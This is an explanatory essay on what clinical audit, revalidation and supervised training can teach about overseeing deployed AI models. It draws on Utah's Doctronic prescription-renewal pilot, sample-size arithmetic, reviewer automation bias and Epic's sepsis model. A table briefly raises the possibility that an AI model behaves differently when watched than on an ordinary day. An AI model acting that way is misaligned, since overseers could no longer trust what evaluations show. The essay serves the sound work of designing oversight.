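# What clinical audit and professional revalidation can and cannot teach about overseeing deployed AI models

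## How medicine checks working doctors, and what a deployed model is

Clinical audit and professional revalidation are two ways a health service checks that qualified doctors still practise well. Audit means measuring care against explicit standards, making changes, and measuring again. Revalidation is the periodic decision on whether a doctor may keep a licence to practise, normally made every five years in the United Kingdom. Doctors work under supervision while they train. Once they qualify, their hospitals and regulator monitor patient outcomes, collect reports of things that went wrong, have colleagues review individual cases and, fairly rarely, take disciplinary action.

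An AI model that reads scans or answers patients' questions can also do well in tests before release and badly a year later, because the patients or the software around it have changed. Someone has to keep checking it while it is in use. Medicine has long done this with people, and has publicly failed at it more than once, so developers, hospitals and regulators have good reason to study its methods. But those methods were developed for human practitioners, and they rely on facts about humans that nobody needed to write down.

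### Seven ways of checking a doctor

Doctors begin their careers under supervision. *Trainer roles requiring recognition*, from HEIW, the body that runs health education in Wales, describes two named seniors for each trainee. The clinical supervisor oversees the trainee's work throughout one placement and gives feedback during it. The educational supervisor follows the trainee across several placements, gathers the evidence and forms a judgement at the end. According to the Peninsula Deanery, which organises training in south-west England, trainees have a formal progress review at least once every 12 months, which determines whether they move on to the next stage.

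Clinical audit looks at patterns of care across many patients. Ivers and Foy (2025), in *Audit, Feedback, and Behaviour Change*, break it into five steps: prepare, choose the criteria, measure performance, make improvements, and measure again to see whether the improvements last. Clinicians run some audits themselves, and national programmes run others. How often results arrive varies widely. Dutch hospital teams get them monthly, while family doctors in Ontario get them twice a year. Giving clinicians a summary of their own measured performance to get them to change their practice is called audit and feedback. The clinicians then decide what to do differently, so the method relies on their wanting to close any gap they see between their performance and the criteria.

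Outcome monitoring compares the results of care, such as deaths or survival after an operation, with an expected figure. HQIP (2021), the partnership that commissions national clinical audits in England and Wales, set two limits based on the standard deviation, a measure of how widely results scatter. A hospital more than two standard deviations from the expected figure triggers an "alert", and one more than three away triggers an "alarm". If results follow the usual bell shape, about one hospital in 44 will pass the first limit on the bad side by chance alone, and about one in 740 will pass the second. *Maintaining Good Clinical Practice* (British Cardiovascular Society, 2019) applied the same two limits to individual heart consultants, using three-year rolling survival figures. A result past a limit is a reason to investigate, and HQIP's current guidance, dated November 2025, includes a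 template for notifying the Care Quality Commission, England's care regulator.

The General Medical Council (GMC) regulates doctors throughout the UK, and its *What is revalidation?* describes how revalidation works. Each doctor collects evidence about their work, including feedback from patients and colleagues and any complaints, and discusses it every year with a specially trained doctor, the appraiser. Every five years a senior doctor, the responsible officer, draws on these discussions to tell the GMC whether the doctor is keeping up to date and giving good care. The GMC then renews the licence, defers the decision or withdraws the licence. Colleagues have a duty to report serious concerns about a doctor when they arise, without waiting for revalidation.

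An incident report records an event that harmed someone or could have done so, so that others can learn from it; it does not judge the doctor involved. In England, staff, patients and members of the public can file one with a national service at any time, and filing is largely voluntary. NHS England's *Patient Safety Event Data Quarterly Publication* (2026) counted 804,069 incidents between January and March 2026; among those with a recorded degree of harm, 94% had caused little or no physical harm. According to NHS England's *Learn from patient safety events (LFPSE) service*, the purpose of reporting is to find new or neglected hazards and act on them across the whole health service.

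Case review, by contrast, examines one patient at a time. Surgeons do this in morbidity and mortality meetings, which are usually held monthly, according to the Royal College of Surgeons of England's *Morbidity and Mortality Meetings* (2018). Cases are selected using criteria agreed in advance, such as deaths in hospital, unplanned readmissions within 30 days and near misses. A consultant who did not treat the patient presents the case, the group discusses it for 10 to 30 minutes, and the chair makes sure someone takes on each agreed action. Serious matters, including concern about one surgeon's practice, go to senior management.

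Discipline is the last resort and affects few doctors. The GMC had 410,566 doctors on its register in 2025. It assessed 13,465 concerns that year and closed 12,146 of them at the first stage because they did not meet the legal threshold for a full investigation. Independent tribunals heard 160 cases, struck 48 doctors off the register, suspended 68 and put conditions on the licences of seven. More than nine in ten of the tribunal cases involved misconduct, a criminal conviction or both, so a doctor who is only falling behind is much more likely to encounter one of the other six mechanisms than discipline.

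### Bristol, Shipman and the end of reliance on trust

The idea of counting results is much older than the obligation on doctors to be checked. Ivers and Foy trace the idea to Florence Nightingale's records from the Crimean War and to Ernest Codman, an early twentieth-century American surgeon who published his own errors under headings such as lack of judgement and lack of technical skill. Before 2012, according to *Reforming regulatory relationships*, a study of revalidation's effects, the regulator examined a registered British doctor only if someone raised a concern. *Professional regulation* (2007), a briefing by the King's Fund, a health policy charity, cites a 2006 official review that found a doctor could work for 30 years after training without another formal assessment of competence. In polling for that review, almost half of respondents thought doctors already had regular assessments,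 and one in five thought these happened every year.

Two scandals made the arrangement impossible to defend. The first involved open-heart surgery on children at the Bristol Royal Infirmary. A public inquiry sat from 1998 to 2001, and its *Final Report* found that from 1991 to 1995, 30 to 35 more children under the age of one died after this surgery than would have died at a typical English unit. In five of the seven years from 1988 to 1994, the death rate was roughly double the rate elsewhere. The inquiry's evidence ruled out the explanation, given by some of the clinicians, that their patients were sicker.

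Clinicians at Bristol recorded operations and deaths, met to discuss them, sent yearly returns to a national register and received national results back. "Bristol was awash with data," the BRI Inquiry wrote, but nobody outside the unit had the job of reading it. The advisory group for specialist services thought that the health authorities or the Royal College of Surgeons was keeping watch, and the College thought that the advisory group or the hospital was. Inside the hospital, the clinicians answered only to themselves, and staff who tried to raise concerns struggled to get a hearing. The inquiry insisted that this was not a story about bad people. One of its nearly 200 recommendations was compulsory periodic revalidation for all healthcare professionals, as a term of their employment contracts.

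The second scandal was about a bad person, Harold Shipman, a trusted family doctor in Hyde, near Manchester. He murdered around 250 of his patients over 20 years, according to the UK Government's *Safeguarding Patients* (2007). He was convicted on 15 counts in January 2000. The inquiry that followed, under the judge Dame Janet Smith, took about 2,500 witness statements and produced six reports running to 5,000 pages, according to *Whither revalidation?* by MDDUS, an organisation that defends doctors in legal disputes.

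The GMC had already proposed, in 2000, that every doctor should show every five years that they were up to date and fit to practise. According to the King's Fund, it later weakened this to a yearly appraisal by the employer and a statement every five years that there were no significant concerns. Smith criticised the weaker version in her fifth report, in December 2004, saying that appraisers were neither expected nor equipped to evaluate whether a doctor was fit to practise.

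*The path to safer patients*, an article on her report, notes that she rejected any suggestion that satisfactory GMC procedures could have prevented Shipman's later crimes. The Government had more confidence in local checks within the health service, and thought it highly unlikely that such abuses could have gone on for so long had those checks existed at the time. Shipman's crimes therefore gave revalidation much of its political force, even though it might well have missed him. Bristol is the better argument for routine checking, since the people there meant well and the evidence was already on file. Statisticians have since gone back over the deaths in both scandals to see how early a running chart would have given a signal.

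In February 2007 the Government concluded that trust in doctors must be "underpinned by objective assurance" and proposed a new system. Every doctor would need to renew a licence every five years, and specialists and family doctors would also have to show competence in their own field, through knowledge tests, patient feedback or observation of their practice. The system that started on 3 December 2012 was more modest. The ministerial statement in Hansard's *Medical Revalidation* (2012) lists the evidence that doctors would bring: participation in annual appraisal, feedback from patients and colleagues, continuing education, reviews of complaints, and clinical outcomes "where appropriate". The list does not include a knowledge test. The GMC's *Evaluating the regulatory impact of medical revalidation* later confirmed that the system did reach most of the profession.

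### What is in use when a model is in use

Unlike hiring a doctor, which brings in one person, deploying an AI model gives a hospital several pieces of software that work together, only one of which is the model itself.

The core of a deployed model is its weights, the numbers (often many billions) that training has adjusted and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A model version is one fixed set of weights. Answering questions does not change the weights. If the developer trains the model further, that produces a new set and therefore a new version.

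Besides the weights, the deployed system includes instructions, tools, filters and routing software. The instructions are standing text that the developer or the hospital places before whatever the user types, and they set out the model's task and its limits. To use a tool, the model issues a command, and a separate program searches a database, looks up a record or books an appointment. Filters are programs that screen inputs and outputs and block some of them. Routing software passes each request to one of several models, perhaps a small, cheap one for simple questions and a larger one for hard ones. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out actions in the world, as an underlying model plus components such as memory and the "scaffolding" code that runs it, acting through tools.

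Everything in that list except the weights can change while the version name stays the same. For example, an assistant might draft replies to patients' messages at a family doctor's practice. On Monday the supplier rewrites one line of the instructions, and the drafts stop mentioning doses. On Tuesday the publisher of the drug database corrects some entries. On Wednesday an engineer tightens a filter, which blocks some messages about self-harm that used to get a reply. On Thursday a routing change sends short messages to a smaller model. The supplier can truthfully tell the practice all week that the main model is the same version, but a patient who sends the same question on Monday morning and on Friday may get quite different answers. A company can also replace the weights while keeping the product's brand name.

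A single version also works in many places at once. Chan and colleagues use the term "agent instance" for the model and its supporting parts as set up for one user, with that user's history, memory and tools. They compare instances to the separate running copies of a program on a computer. Instances need not be physically separate, because the same hardware can process requests from many of them in one batch. Two instances of the same version can behave differently, so Chan and colleagues think they may deserve different treatment. Only the available computing power limits the number of instances. A family doctor sees one patient at a time, whereas one version of a popular model can be in thousands of conversations at once and serve millions of people in a week.

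None of these instances is a legal entity. Chan and colleagues make this point about AI agents and propose ways to tie an agent's actions to a human or a company, much as number plates and registries tie a car to its driver. A doctor needs no such link, because the person who gives the treatment also answers for it.

The medical mechanisms take at least five things about the practitioner for granted.

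| What the mechanisms assume | What it means for a doctor |
|---|---|
| A stable identity | The doctor who passed last year's appraisal is the one who sees patients this year. |
| Personal accountability | A named person answers for the care and can lose a licence over it. |
| Slow change | Skill and habits shift over months and years, so a periodic check stays current for a while. |
| Independent error | When one doctor makes a mistake, the others do not all make it at the same moment. |
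| Similar conduct, watched or not | What an assessor sees is close to what patients get on an ordinary day. |

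## Supervised practice before independence

Doctors become independent one task at a time. A trainee may put in drips alone long before leading a resuscitation, and a surgeon with decades of experience may be observed again when learning a new kind of operation. People who have seen the doctor's work decide when to loosen supervision. Utah is now trying the same approach with an AI system that renews prescriptions. The state has published the contract and some early results, so readers can follow in detail how supervised practice works when applied to AI.

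### How a doctor earns independence

Olle ten Cate, a Dutch researcher in medical education, proposed in *Entrustability of Professional Activities and Competency-Based Training* (2005) that supervisors should make entrustment decisions about whole units of work, such as admitting a patient or handing over a ward at night. The scale that grew out of this idea has five levels. At the first, the trainee only watches. At the next three, the trainee does the task with the supervisor in the room, then with the supervisor near enough to come quickly, then alone with at most a later check. At the fifth, the trainee supervises others. To move a trainee up the scale for a task, the supervisor has to predict how the trainee will handle cases that nobody has seen yet.

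Tara Kennedy and colleagues (2008), in *Point-of-Care Assessment of Medical Trainee Competence for Independent Clinical Work*, found that supervisors deciding whether a trainee could work independently looked for conscientiousness, truthfulness and a sense of one's own limits as well as skill. A trainee who calls for help when a case is beyond their ability is safer to leave alone than a more skilled one who doesn't.

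Qualified doctors are also reviewed when they take on new procedures. American hospitals grant each doctor privileges, meaning permission to carry out particular procedures there. The Joint Commission, which accredits most of these hospitals, requires a period of focused review for every new privilege, even for senior doctors. One common method is proctoring, in which an experienced colleague watches the first few cases and reports on them. The hospital decides how many cases are enough, and the number is often small.

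Supervisors are not very good at judging trainees when they rely on general impressions. *Faculty and the Observation of Trainees' Clinical Skills* (Holmboe, 2004) describes experiments in which senior doctors watched videos of a trainee whose performance researchers had scripted to be marginal. The doctors missed about two thirds of the errors. A checklist roughly doubled the share they caught, but about two thirds of the doctors still rated the trainee satisfactory or better overall.

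Supervisors judge trainees better when asked a more concrete question. Jennifer Weller and colleagues (2014), in *Can I Leave the Theatre?*, analysed 338 assessments of trainee anaesthetists in which supervisors gave conventional marks and also recorded how closely they had needed to supervise the case. The supervision scores were much more reliable than the conventional marks, and they identified trainees who were performing below expectations. This is probably because anaesthetists decide how closely to supervise trainees every day and live with the consequences.

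### What Utah agreed with Doctronic

Doctronic is a company whose AI system discusses symptoms with patients and offers them video visits with doctors. In October 2025 it signed a 12-month contract with Utah. The signed version is still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. The prescription renewal service went live in January 2026. Mello (2026), in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, thought the service responded to a real problem, since many patients struggle to see a doctor and doctors aren't paid for handling renewals.

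The system may only renew existing prescriptions, for 30, 60 or 90 days, from a list of about 190 drugs for long-term conditions. It may not start a drug or change a dose. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records. It then asks the patient about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. It approves the renewal if the answers fit the guidelines and otherwise escalates the case to a physician.

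Supervision loosens in three phases.

| Phase | Cases | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every decision, before the prescription reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, after the event |
| Three | All later renewals | 5–10% each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and a yearly review of the whole system |

This looks a lot like the entrustment scale, but the contract sets no standard for moving up. It requires Doctronic to measure how often physicians agree with the system, how often the system approves requests and how often prescriptions reach the pharmacy, but sets no required level for any of these measures.

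The evidence from before the launch concerned urgent care, not prescription renewals. In its proposal, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care video and phone consultations, in which the system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. The company's two founders were among the study's authors. Diagnosing a new patient is arguably harder than renewing a blood pressure tablet, but the danger in a renewal is that something has changed since the last visit and the patient doesn't mention it. A supervisor who had watched a trainee only in urgent care would still want to see them handle repeat prescriptions.

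Later accounts of phase two conflict. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported, seven months into the partnership, that the company would check a 10% sample of cases in that phase. But in April 2026 the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* described a clinician reviewing prescriptions soon after they go out, which fits the contract. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, as it stood on 24 October 2026, lists changes to the contract, and a smaller sample in phase two is not among them. The signed requirement to review every case in phase two therefore appears to stand, and the 10% sample probably belongs to phase three.

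The rule for ending phase one did change. The Office now moves drugs forward in groups, each after 250 prescriptions in that group and only with the Office's approval. MedBound Times' *Utah Becomes First State to Launch AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) was already describing a count of 250 for each class of medication in January, when the signed contract still had a single count for all drugs. The new rule is an improvement because 250 cases spread over 190 drugs come to little more than one each, so under a single count, uneventful antihistamine renewals could have helped to release blood thinners. Counting by group is also closer to how medicine entrusts individual tasks.

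The unit being counted has also changed, from patients in the contract to prescriptions in the new rule. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many people return almost immediately for a second or third prescription. The 250 prescriptions may therefore come from far fewer than 250 people, and a reviewer learns less from three renewals for one patient than from one renewal for each of three patients.

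### The first five months

Utah published results in May 2026, while the pilot was still in phase one. Each percentage has a different denominator, and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* lists them. The last column below converts every percentage to a number per 100 requests.

| Result | Share | Share of what | Per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| System recommended renewal | 72% | All requests | 72 |
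| First physician agreed | 91% | Recommended renewals | 66 |
| At least one of two physicians agreed | 97% | Recommended renewals | 70 |
| System escalated the case | 28% | All requests | 28 |
| Physician agreed with the escalation | 69% | Escalated cases | 19 |
| Physician thought it overcautious | 31% | Escalated cases | 9 |

Neither news account gives the number of cases, which affects how precise the agreement rate is. If there had been 200 requests, 144 would have led to a recommendation, and chance alone would allow a true agreement rate anywhere from about 86% to 96%.

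The 97% agreement score needs more careful interpretation than the other figures because a second review could only raise it. When the first physician agreed with the system, the case was closed. When the first physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case, and it counted as agreement if the second physician thought the renewal appropriate. If the second physician had decided by coin toss, half of the 9% of cases in dispute would have counted as agreement, and the score would have been 95.5%.

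A fairer estimate is that both physicians would have approved about 85% of the recommended renewals. The first physician objected to 9% and both objected to 3%, so in 6% only the first objected. If the second physicians are much like the first, they would have objected to about another 6% that the first had let through. On the same assumption, two physicians would agree in 88% of cases. This fits the claim in *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the licensing board, that reviewers agree with the system as often as they agree with one another. But the assumption is a big one, because the second physicians were looking at cases that a colleague had already queried. A proper test would give two physicians the same random set of cases without telling either what the other thought.

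Agreement also means less here than it seems to, because the physicians judged whether renewal was appropriate from the information the system had gathered. A supervisor in the room with a trainee can notice that the patient is short of breath, or ask a question the trainee forgot. Doctronic's reviewers see only what the system recorded, so if it never asks about a recent fall, the reviewer may never learn of it and so make the same mistake.

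The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy examined this weakness in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). It listed what a full medical record holds and a dispensing record lacks: blood results over time, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses, and notes from a visit at which another doctor stopped the drug. It also noted that ordinary renewals often fall short of this standard. Covering clinicians work through queues of requests without much individual review, and pharmacists in most states may extend some prescriptions from the dispensing history alone. The Office therefore decided against making the full record compulsory. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free appointment with a clinician, and document the reason when patients decline.

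That comparison is reasonable within limits, because a new service need not beat an ideal that few clinics meet. But the Office concedes that missing history matters most in long-term illness, and that the safety of these renewals "currently cannot be characterized with confidence", partly because nobody knows how the people who choose the service differ from those who don't.

It also proposed tighter rules for particular drugs. Patients on the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban would answer questions about bleeding before each refill and see a physician at around day 90. Flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms, would come off the list. The list supposedly excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, and outside clinicians had vetted it before launch. Yet the memo called for blood tests on several drugs that were still on it. The Office has since removed flecainide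 and butalbital, a headache drug. Some of the most useful supervision in the pilot has come from people arguing about which tasks the system should have at all.

About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received two monthly reports, and neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Office's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The company's analysis put every disagreement between no risk and minor-to-moderate risk, but both the reviewing physicians and whoever rated the disagreements worked for Doctronic.

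When Mello wrote in March 2026, there was no plan for an independent evaluation. The State has since started one, and its slides for the board list third-party validation of the reported data among the improvements to the pilot. The Office's October FAQ doesn't include any findings from the evaluation or list any drug group that has moved to phase two. The contract's first term also ended in October, and the Office said that renewal wouldn't be automatic and that it would have to decide whether to continue.

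By then the state was adding pilots, having refused in April to suspend the first when the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) demanded it. A second refill pilot, with Legion Health, covers only psychiatric drugs, according to the Office. In October, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported three more pilots, which could end with no human reviewing care plans and medications. They cover prescription renewals, acne care and physiotherapy after childbirth. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reported that the plan includes outside evaluators.

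### How much a clean record proves

Suppose physicians review 250 renewals and find no harm. The true rate of harm could be zero, or just low enough that no harm appeared in 250 cases. Statisticians have a shortcut for this situation, which James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand popularized among doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983).

If each case independently has a probability *p* of harm, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound, the highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record, is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. It is almost exactly 3/*n*. After 250 clean cases, the bound is 3/250, or 1.2%. After 1,250, the end of phase two under the original terms, it is 0.24%.

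Whether that is good enough depends on how many patients the system will go on to serve. Over 100,000 renewals, a rate of 1.2% would mean 1,200 people harmed, and 0.24% would mean 240. The true numbers may be far lower, but the record could not rule these out. The system recommended renewal in only 72% of cases, so 250 requests would yield about 180 approvals. Wrong approvals can only occur among those 180, and 180 approvals without an error would give an upper bound of 1.7% on the error rate.

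The sampling in phase three catches common faults much better than rare ones. If physicians review 100 renewals a month and one renewal in 1,000 contains a dangerous error, the chance that a month's sample includes at least one such error is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%. Over a year it reaches about 70%. Reviewers would need about 3,000 cases, or two and a half years, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If those 100 renewals are a 10% sample, the service is renewing 1,000 prescriptions a month and making about one dangerous error a month.

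Proctors let surgeons operate independently after far fewer than 250 cases, but there are reasons to set a harder test for an AI system. The hospital already knows a lot about the surgeon from years of training, examinations, references and a long record of similar operations. We also have a fairly good theory of how humans fail, and a surgeon who has removed ten gallbladders well is unlikely to lose that basic competence on the eleventh. Nobody can yet say with the same confidence which cases an AI system will treat as similar, so a run of successes is weaker evidence of how it will handle cases that look similar to us. A fault in a model version is also present everywhere that version is used, whereas a surgeon's mistakes affect only that surgeon's patients.

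This arithmetic assumes the system stays the same while the cases accumulate. Doctronic's proposal, which forms part of the contract, provides for regular updates and for feeding clinical outcomes back into training. Adam Oskowitz, the other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more medications in response to the overcautious escalations. No clause in the contract restarts the count of 250 or 1,000 after a change to the model, its instructions or anything else. The Office must give written approval for amendments to the proposal, but the contract does not treat an ordinary update as an amendment.

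The analogy with a trainee fails here. A trainee who takes advice after case 100 is still the same trainee at case 101, and supervisors can usually assume that the advice did not erase other things the trainee had learned. But retraining a model to be less cautious with one drug can change its behaviour with another. If a company updated its system every month and physicians reviewed 100 cases between updates, a clean record for each version would support an upper bound on its error rate no lower than 3%. TechTarget reports Mello's related worry that a vendor may make significant changes after adoption without the scrutiny the original version received.

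Restarting the count after every change would also have drawbacks. A company might put off a safety fix to avoid another 250 reviews, and phase one might never end. Unlike a trainee, a new version of the software could redo all the old cases overnight, and physicians could then review only those where its decision had changed. Doctronic has promised to log every decision point, so much of the data for this should exist. The method would test the new version's judgement better than its questioning, because the new version may ask something that the old one didn't, and the log won't contain the patient's answer.

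### Reviewers who defer to the machine

People tend to follow a computer's suggestion even when they would have done better alone. In *Automation Bias* (2012), Kate Goddard and colleagues reviewed research on computer advice, much of it in medicine, and estimated that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

In a later experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade how suspicious breast scans looked. The radiologists saw a suggested grade that they believed came from an AI, but the researchers had made some of these grades wrong on purpose. Inexperienced readers chose the right grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Experience helped, but the most experienced readers' accuracy still fell from 82% to about 45%.

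Doctronic's physicians review a decision the system has already made, using a history it has already written. They don't approve everything automatically. They queried 9% of the renewals it recommended and thought 31% of its escalations were unnecessary. The much higher rate of disagreement over escalations could mean that the system is cautious, as the State of Utah believes, or that physicians employed by a renewal service lean towards renewing, and the published figures fit both explanations.

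Deference also makes a clean record weaker evidence of safety, because reviewers who defer miss some harmful renewals. If they catch only a share *s* of them, a clean record of *n* cases supports an upper bound of 3/(*n* × *s*) on the rate of harmful renewals. After 250 cases, the bound is 1.2% if reviewers catch every harmful renewal and 2.4% if they catch half. If they catch about a third, like the senior doctors who watched Holmboe's videos without a checklist, it is around 3.6%.

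A state or a company could measure *s* fairly cheaply by slipping prepared cases into the queue, each with a known error, and counting how many the physicians catch. Airport security does this with fake images of weapons. It could also ask physicians, for a random part of the caseload, to record their own decision before they see the system's. This takes longer, which is a drawback for a company with a waiting list, but it would make the concordance rate, the share of cases in which reviewer and system agree, a comparison of two separate opinions.

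### Tying autonomy to the record

Utah seems to have learned from its first contract, as the Office describes a stricter process for its newer pilots in diagnosis and treatment, such as one for mild acne. Two independent Utah-licensed physicians must approve every prescription before it goes out. The company can apply for lighter review only after at least 95% agreement across hundreds of cases, with no missed "hard stops", which are fixed rules that block the system, for example when the patient is pregnant. Physicians then review prescriptions after they go out, first weekly and later monthly in a sample of at least 10%. The company must report a severe event within 24 hours, and the system immediately returns to full human review.

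This supplies the pass mark that Doctronic's contract lacks, and it allows supervision to be tightened as well as relaxed. Under the 95% rule, Doctronic's first results would have failed if the state had counted only the first reviewer's 91%, but passed if it had used the combined 97%. The FAQ does not specify how to combine two physicians' opinions into one figure for the new pilots, and companies will prefer the method that gives them the higher score.

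The rule about hard stops is also less demanding than it sounds. Out of 300 clean cases, perhaps 30 involve a patient who should trigger one. Even if the system misses none of them, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 10%. A company could get far more evidence by testing the system on invented patients, and the state plans to have outside auditors stress-test these rules. The published rules send a pilot back to full review after harm occurs, but not after a model update that could cause it.

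*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Kevin Feng and colleagues, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy for AI agents in general, based on the human's role: operating the agent, collaborating with it, advising it, approving its actions or merely observing. The paper suggests that a third party issue certificates capping the level at which a given agent may work in a given setting. A capable agent can then still have little autonomy, much as a brilliant new surgeon still has a proctor. Utah's slides raise the related possibility of a state-monitored "digital residency".

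Any such scheme needs enough reviewers in reserve to return to full review. Suppose a service renews 20,000 prescriptions a month and has performed well enough that physicians check only 10% of them. At five minutes a case, the sample takes about 170 hours a month, roughly the work of one full-time physician. After a severe event, the service has to return to full review, which takes almost 1,700 hours a month, or about ten physicians. A hospital can put one surgeon back under supervision because it already employs colleagues who can supervise. An AI company that has hired only one reviewer would have to find nine more immediately or stop issuing prescriptions that its patients still need.

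## Auditing practice against a standard and feeding back the result

Physicians can't check every decision forever, which is why Doctronic's contract eventually moves to monthly samples. Clinical audit also samples past cases, but it relies on doctors caring about the result. A deployed model never receives its audit report, so a person has to change the system, and the change may break something that used to work.

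### The audit cycle, step by step

English lung screening programmes use software that marks nodules, which are small spots on a CT scan that are usually harmless but can be early cancers. *An audit to assess the quality of artificial intelligence (AI)/computer aided detection*, from the Royal College of Radiologists, is a template for checking this software. It follows the same cycle a department would use to audit its doctors.

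The auditors start with the template's two criteria. The software should make fewer than two false marks per scan, and its performance should fall within the range the manufacturer claims. The target is for 100% of scans to meet both criteria. The auditors then take a sample of scans (the template suggests 50), and an experienced radiologist picks out the false marks. The auditors also record the software's name and version. If the software misses the target, the department discusses the findings, reports them to the supplier and plans another audit.

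A sample of 50 scans will expose a gross failure but not much else. By the 3/*n* rule, 50 scans that all pass are still compatible with a failure rate as high as 6%. Sensitivity, the share of real nodules that the software finds, is even harder to estimate. If the 50 scans contain 30 nodules and the software finds 27, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the true figure could be from about 74% to 97%. The second target is also awkward to apply scan by scan, since a scan with one nodule can only score 0% or 100%.

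Choosing the wrong criterion can damage an audit more than using a small sample. In March 2026, University College London Hospitals (UCLH, 2026) reported a trial in which AI moved suspicious chest X-rays up the queue. Patients with lung cancer did not get a diagnosis any sooner. The health service wants patients to have a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, but hospitals routinely missed that standard with or without the AI. The software could still have scored perfectly in an audit of its accuracy alone.

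### How much feedback changes doctors

The latest edition of *Audit and feedback*, a review by the international medical evidence network Cochrane, covers 292 randomised studies published up to June 2020. The main analysis uses 177 of them, which compared audit and feedback with a control group and measured how often clinicians followed a desired practice. The median gain was 2.7 percentage points. The meta-analysis, which pools the studies statistically, found a mean gain of 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2). If 60 patients in 100 were getting the right treatment before, the median gain would bring that to about 63 and the mean gain to about 66.

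The two averages differ partly because the gains are skewed. The middle half of the 558 outcomes ran from 0.0 to 8.6 points, a range that extends much further above the median than below it. A few large gains raise the mean without changing the median. For example, gains of 0, 1, 3, 8 and 20 points have a median of 3 and a mean of 6.4. The median also counts every outcome equally, while the meta-analysis gives more weight to larger studies and allows for several outcomes coming from the same study. A hospital planning a single programme should probably expect a gain near the median, though at least a quarter of the outcomes showed no gain or a loss.

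Some programmes have done far better. Ivers and Foy describe a trial in 25 rural Chinese hospitals, where doctors met each month to review their antibiotic prescribing for children with coughs and colds, and the heaviest prescribers had to explain their decisions. Within six months the prescribing rate fell from 82% to 40%, compared with a fall from 75% to 70% in the comparison group. The doctors also received guidelines and training, and parents received some teaching, so the improvement can't all be credited to feedback. In a trial of 144 general practices in West Yorkshire, a package built around feedback cut high-risk prescribing from 7.2% to 5.2% but did not improve diabetes control, which, unlike prescribing, also depends on what patients do at home.

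The Cochrane reviewers also looked for features associated with larger effects. These associations are weaker evidence than the average effects, because nobody assigned the features at random across the 177 studies, and a team that recruits a respected colleague to deliver feedback may be better organised in other ways. Some of the features depend on a doctor's feelings about colleagues and reputation, while the others would help anyone trying to improve.

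| Feature | How it may help with a doctor | What remains with a model |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with top peers | Pride and rivalry | Nothing for the model, though it may embarrass the supplier |
| A local champion the doctor knows | Criticism is easier to take from someone trusted | Nothing for the model, though it may persuade the staff who run it |
| Discussion as well as a written report | The doctor can question the figures and commit to a change | The same, for the staff who run it |
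| Plenty of room for improvement | There is more to gain | Unchanged |
| A benchmark to reach | The doctor knows what counts as good enough | Unchanged, and engineers can test against it |
| Data on the individual | The doctor can't assume the problem lies with colleagues | Data on one version at one site, in place of the supplier's overall average |
| A specific action plan | A score becomes a task | The plan names the part to change and who will change it |

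The features in the first three rows still matter, because people decide whether to fix a model. According to Ivers and Foy, clinicians commonly respond to poor results by saying that their patients are different, that the data are inadequate or that they don't know how to do better. A model's supplier can give a hospital the same explanations, and has a commercial reason to do so.

The Cochrane reviewers were surprised to find that repeated feedback was associated with smaller effects. *Audit and feedback to change diagnostic image ordering practices* also found the largest effects in studies that sent only one or two reports. Doctors may stop reading the reports, or organisers may keep sending them to the places where the first one failed. Neither explanation would be a reason to measure a model less often, since a model can't tire of feedback and may have changed since the last audit.

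### When the hospital's figures differ from the supplier's

The best-known warning about relying on a supplier's figures comes from a model that scored hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, an American company that sells electronic patient records, included the model in its product, and hundreds of hospitals used it. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital.

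Wong and colleagues used a standard measure, the probability that the model gives a patient who develops sepsis a higher score than one who doesn't. Random guessing would give 0.5. Epic's documents reported figures between 0.76 and 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63. At the alert level the hospital used, the model flagged 18% of all stays and still missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

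Part of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis and of when it begins. In a later Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Fahad Kamran and colleagues measured how much the timing of predictions matters. The Epic model scored 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole stay, 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 when they counted only those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture. Much of the model's apparent skill therefore came from using signs that doctors were already worried. Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

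Local differences affect imaging tools too. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* tested one product in two countries without adjusting its settings and found that the product's performance varied from centre to centre.

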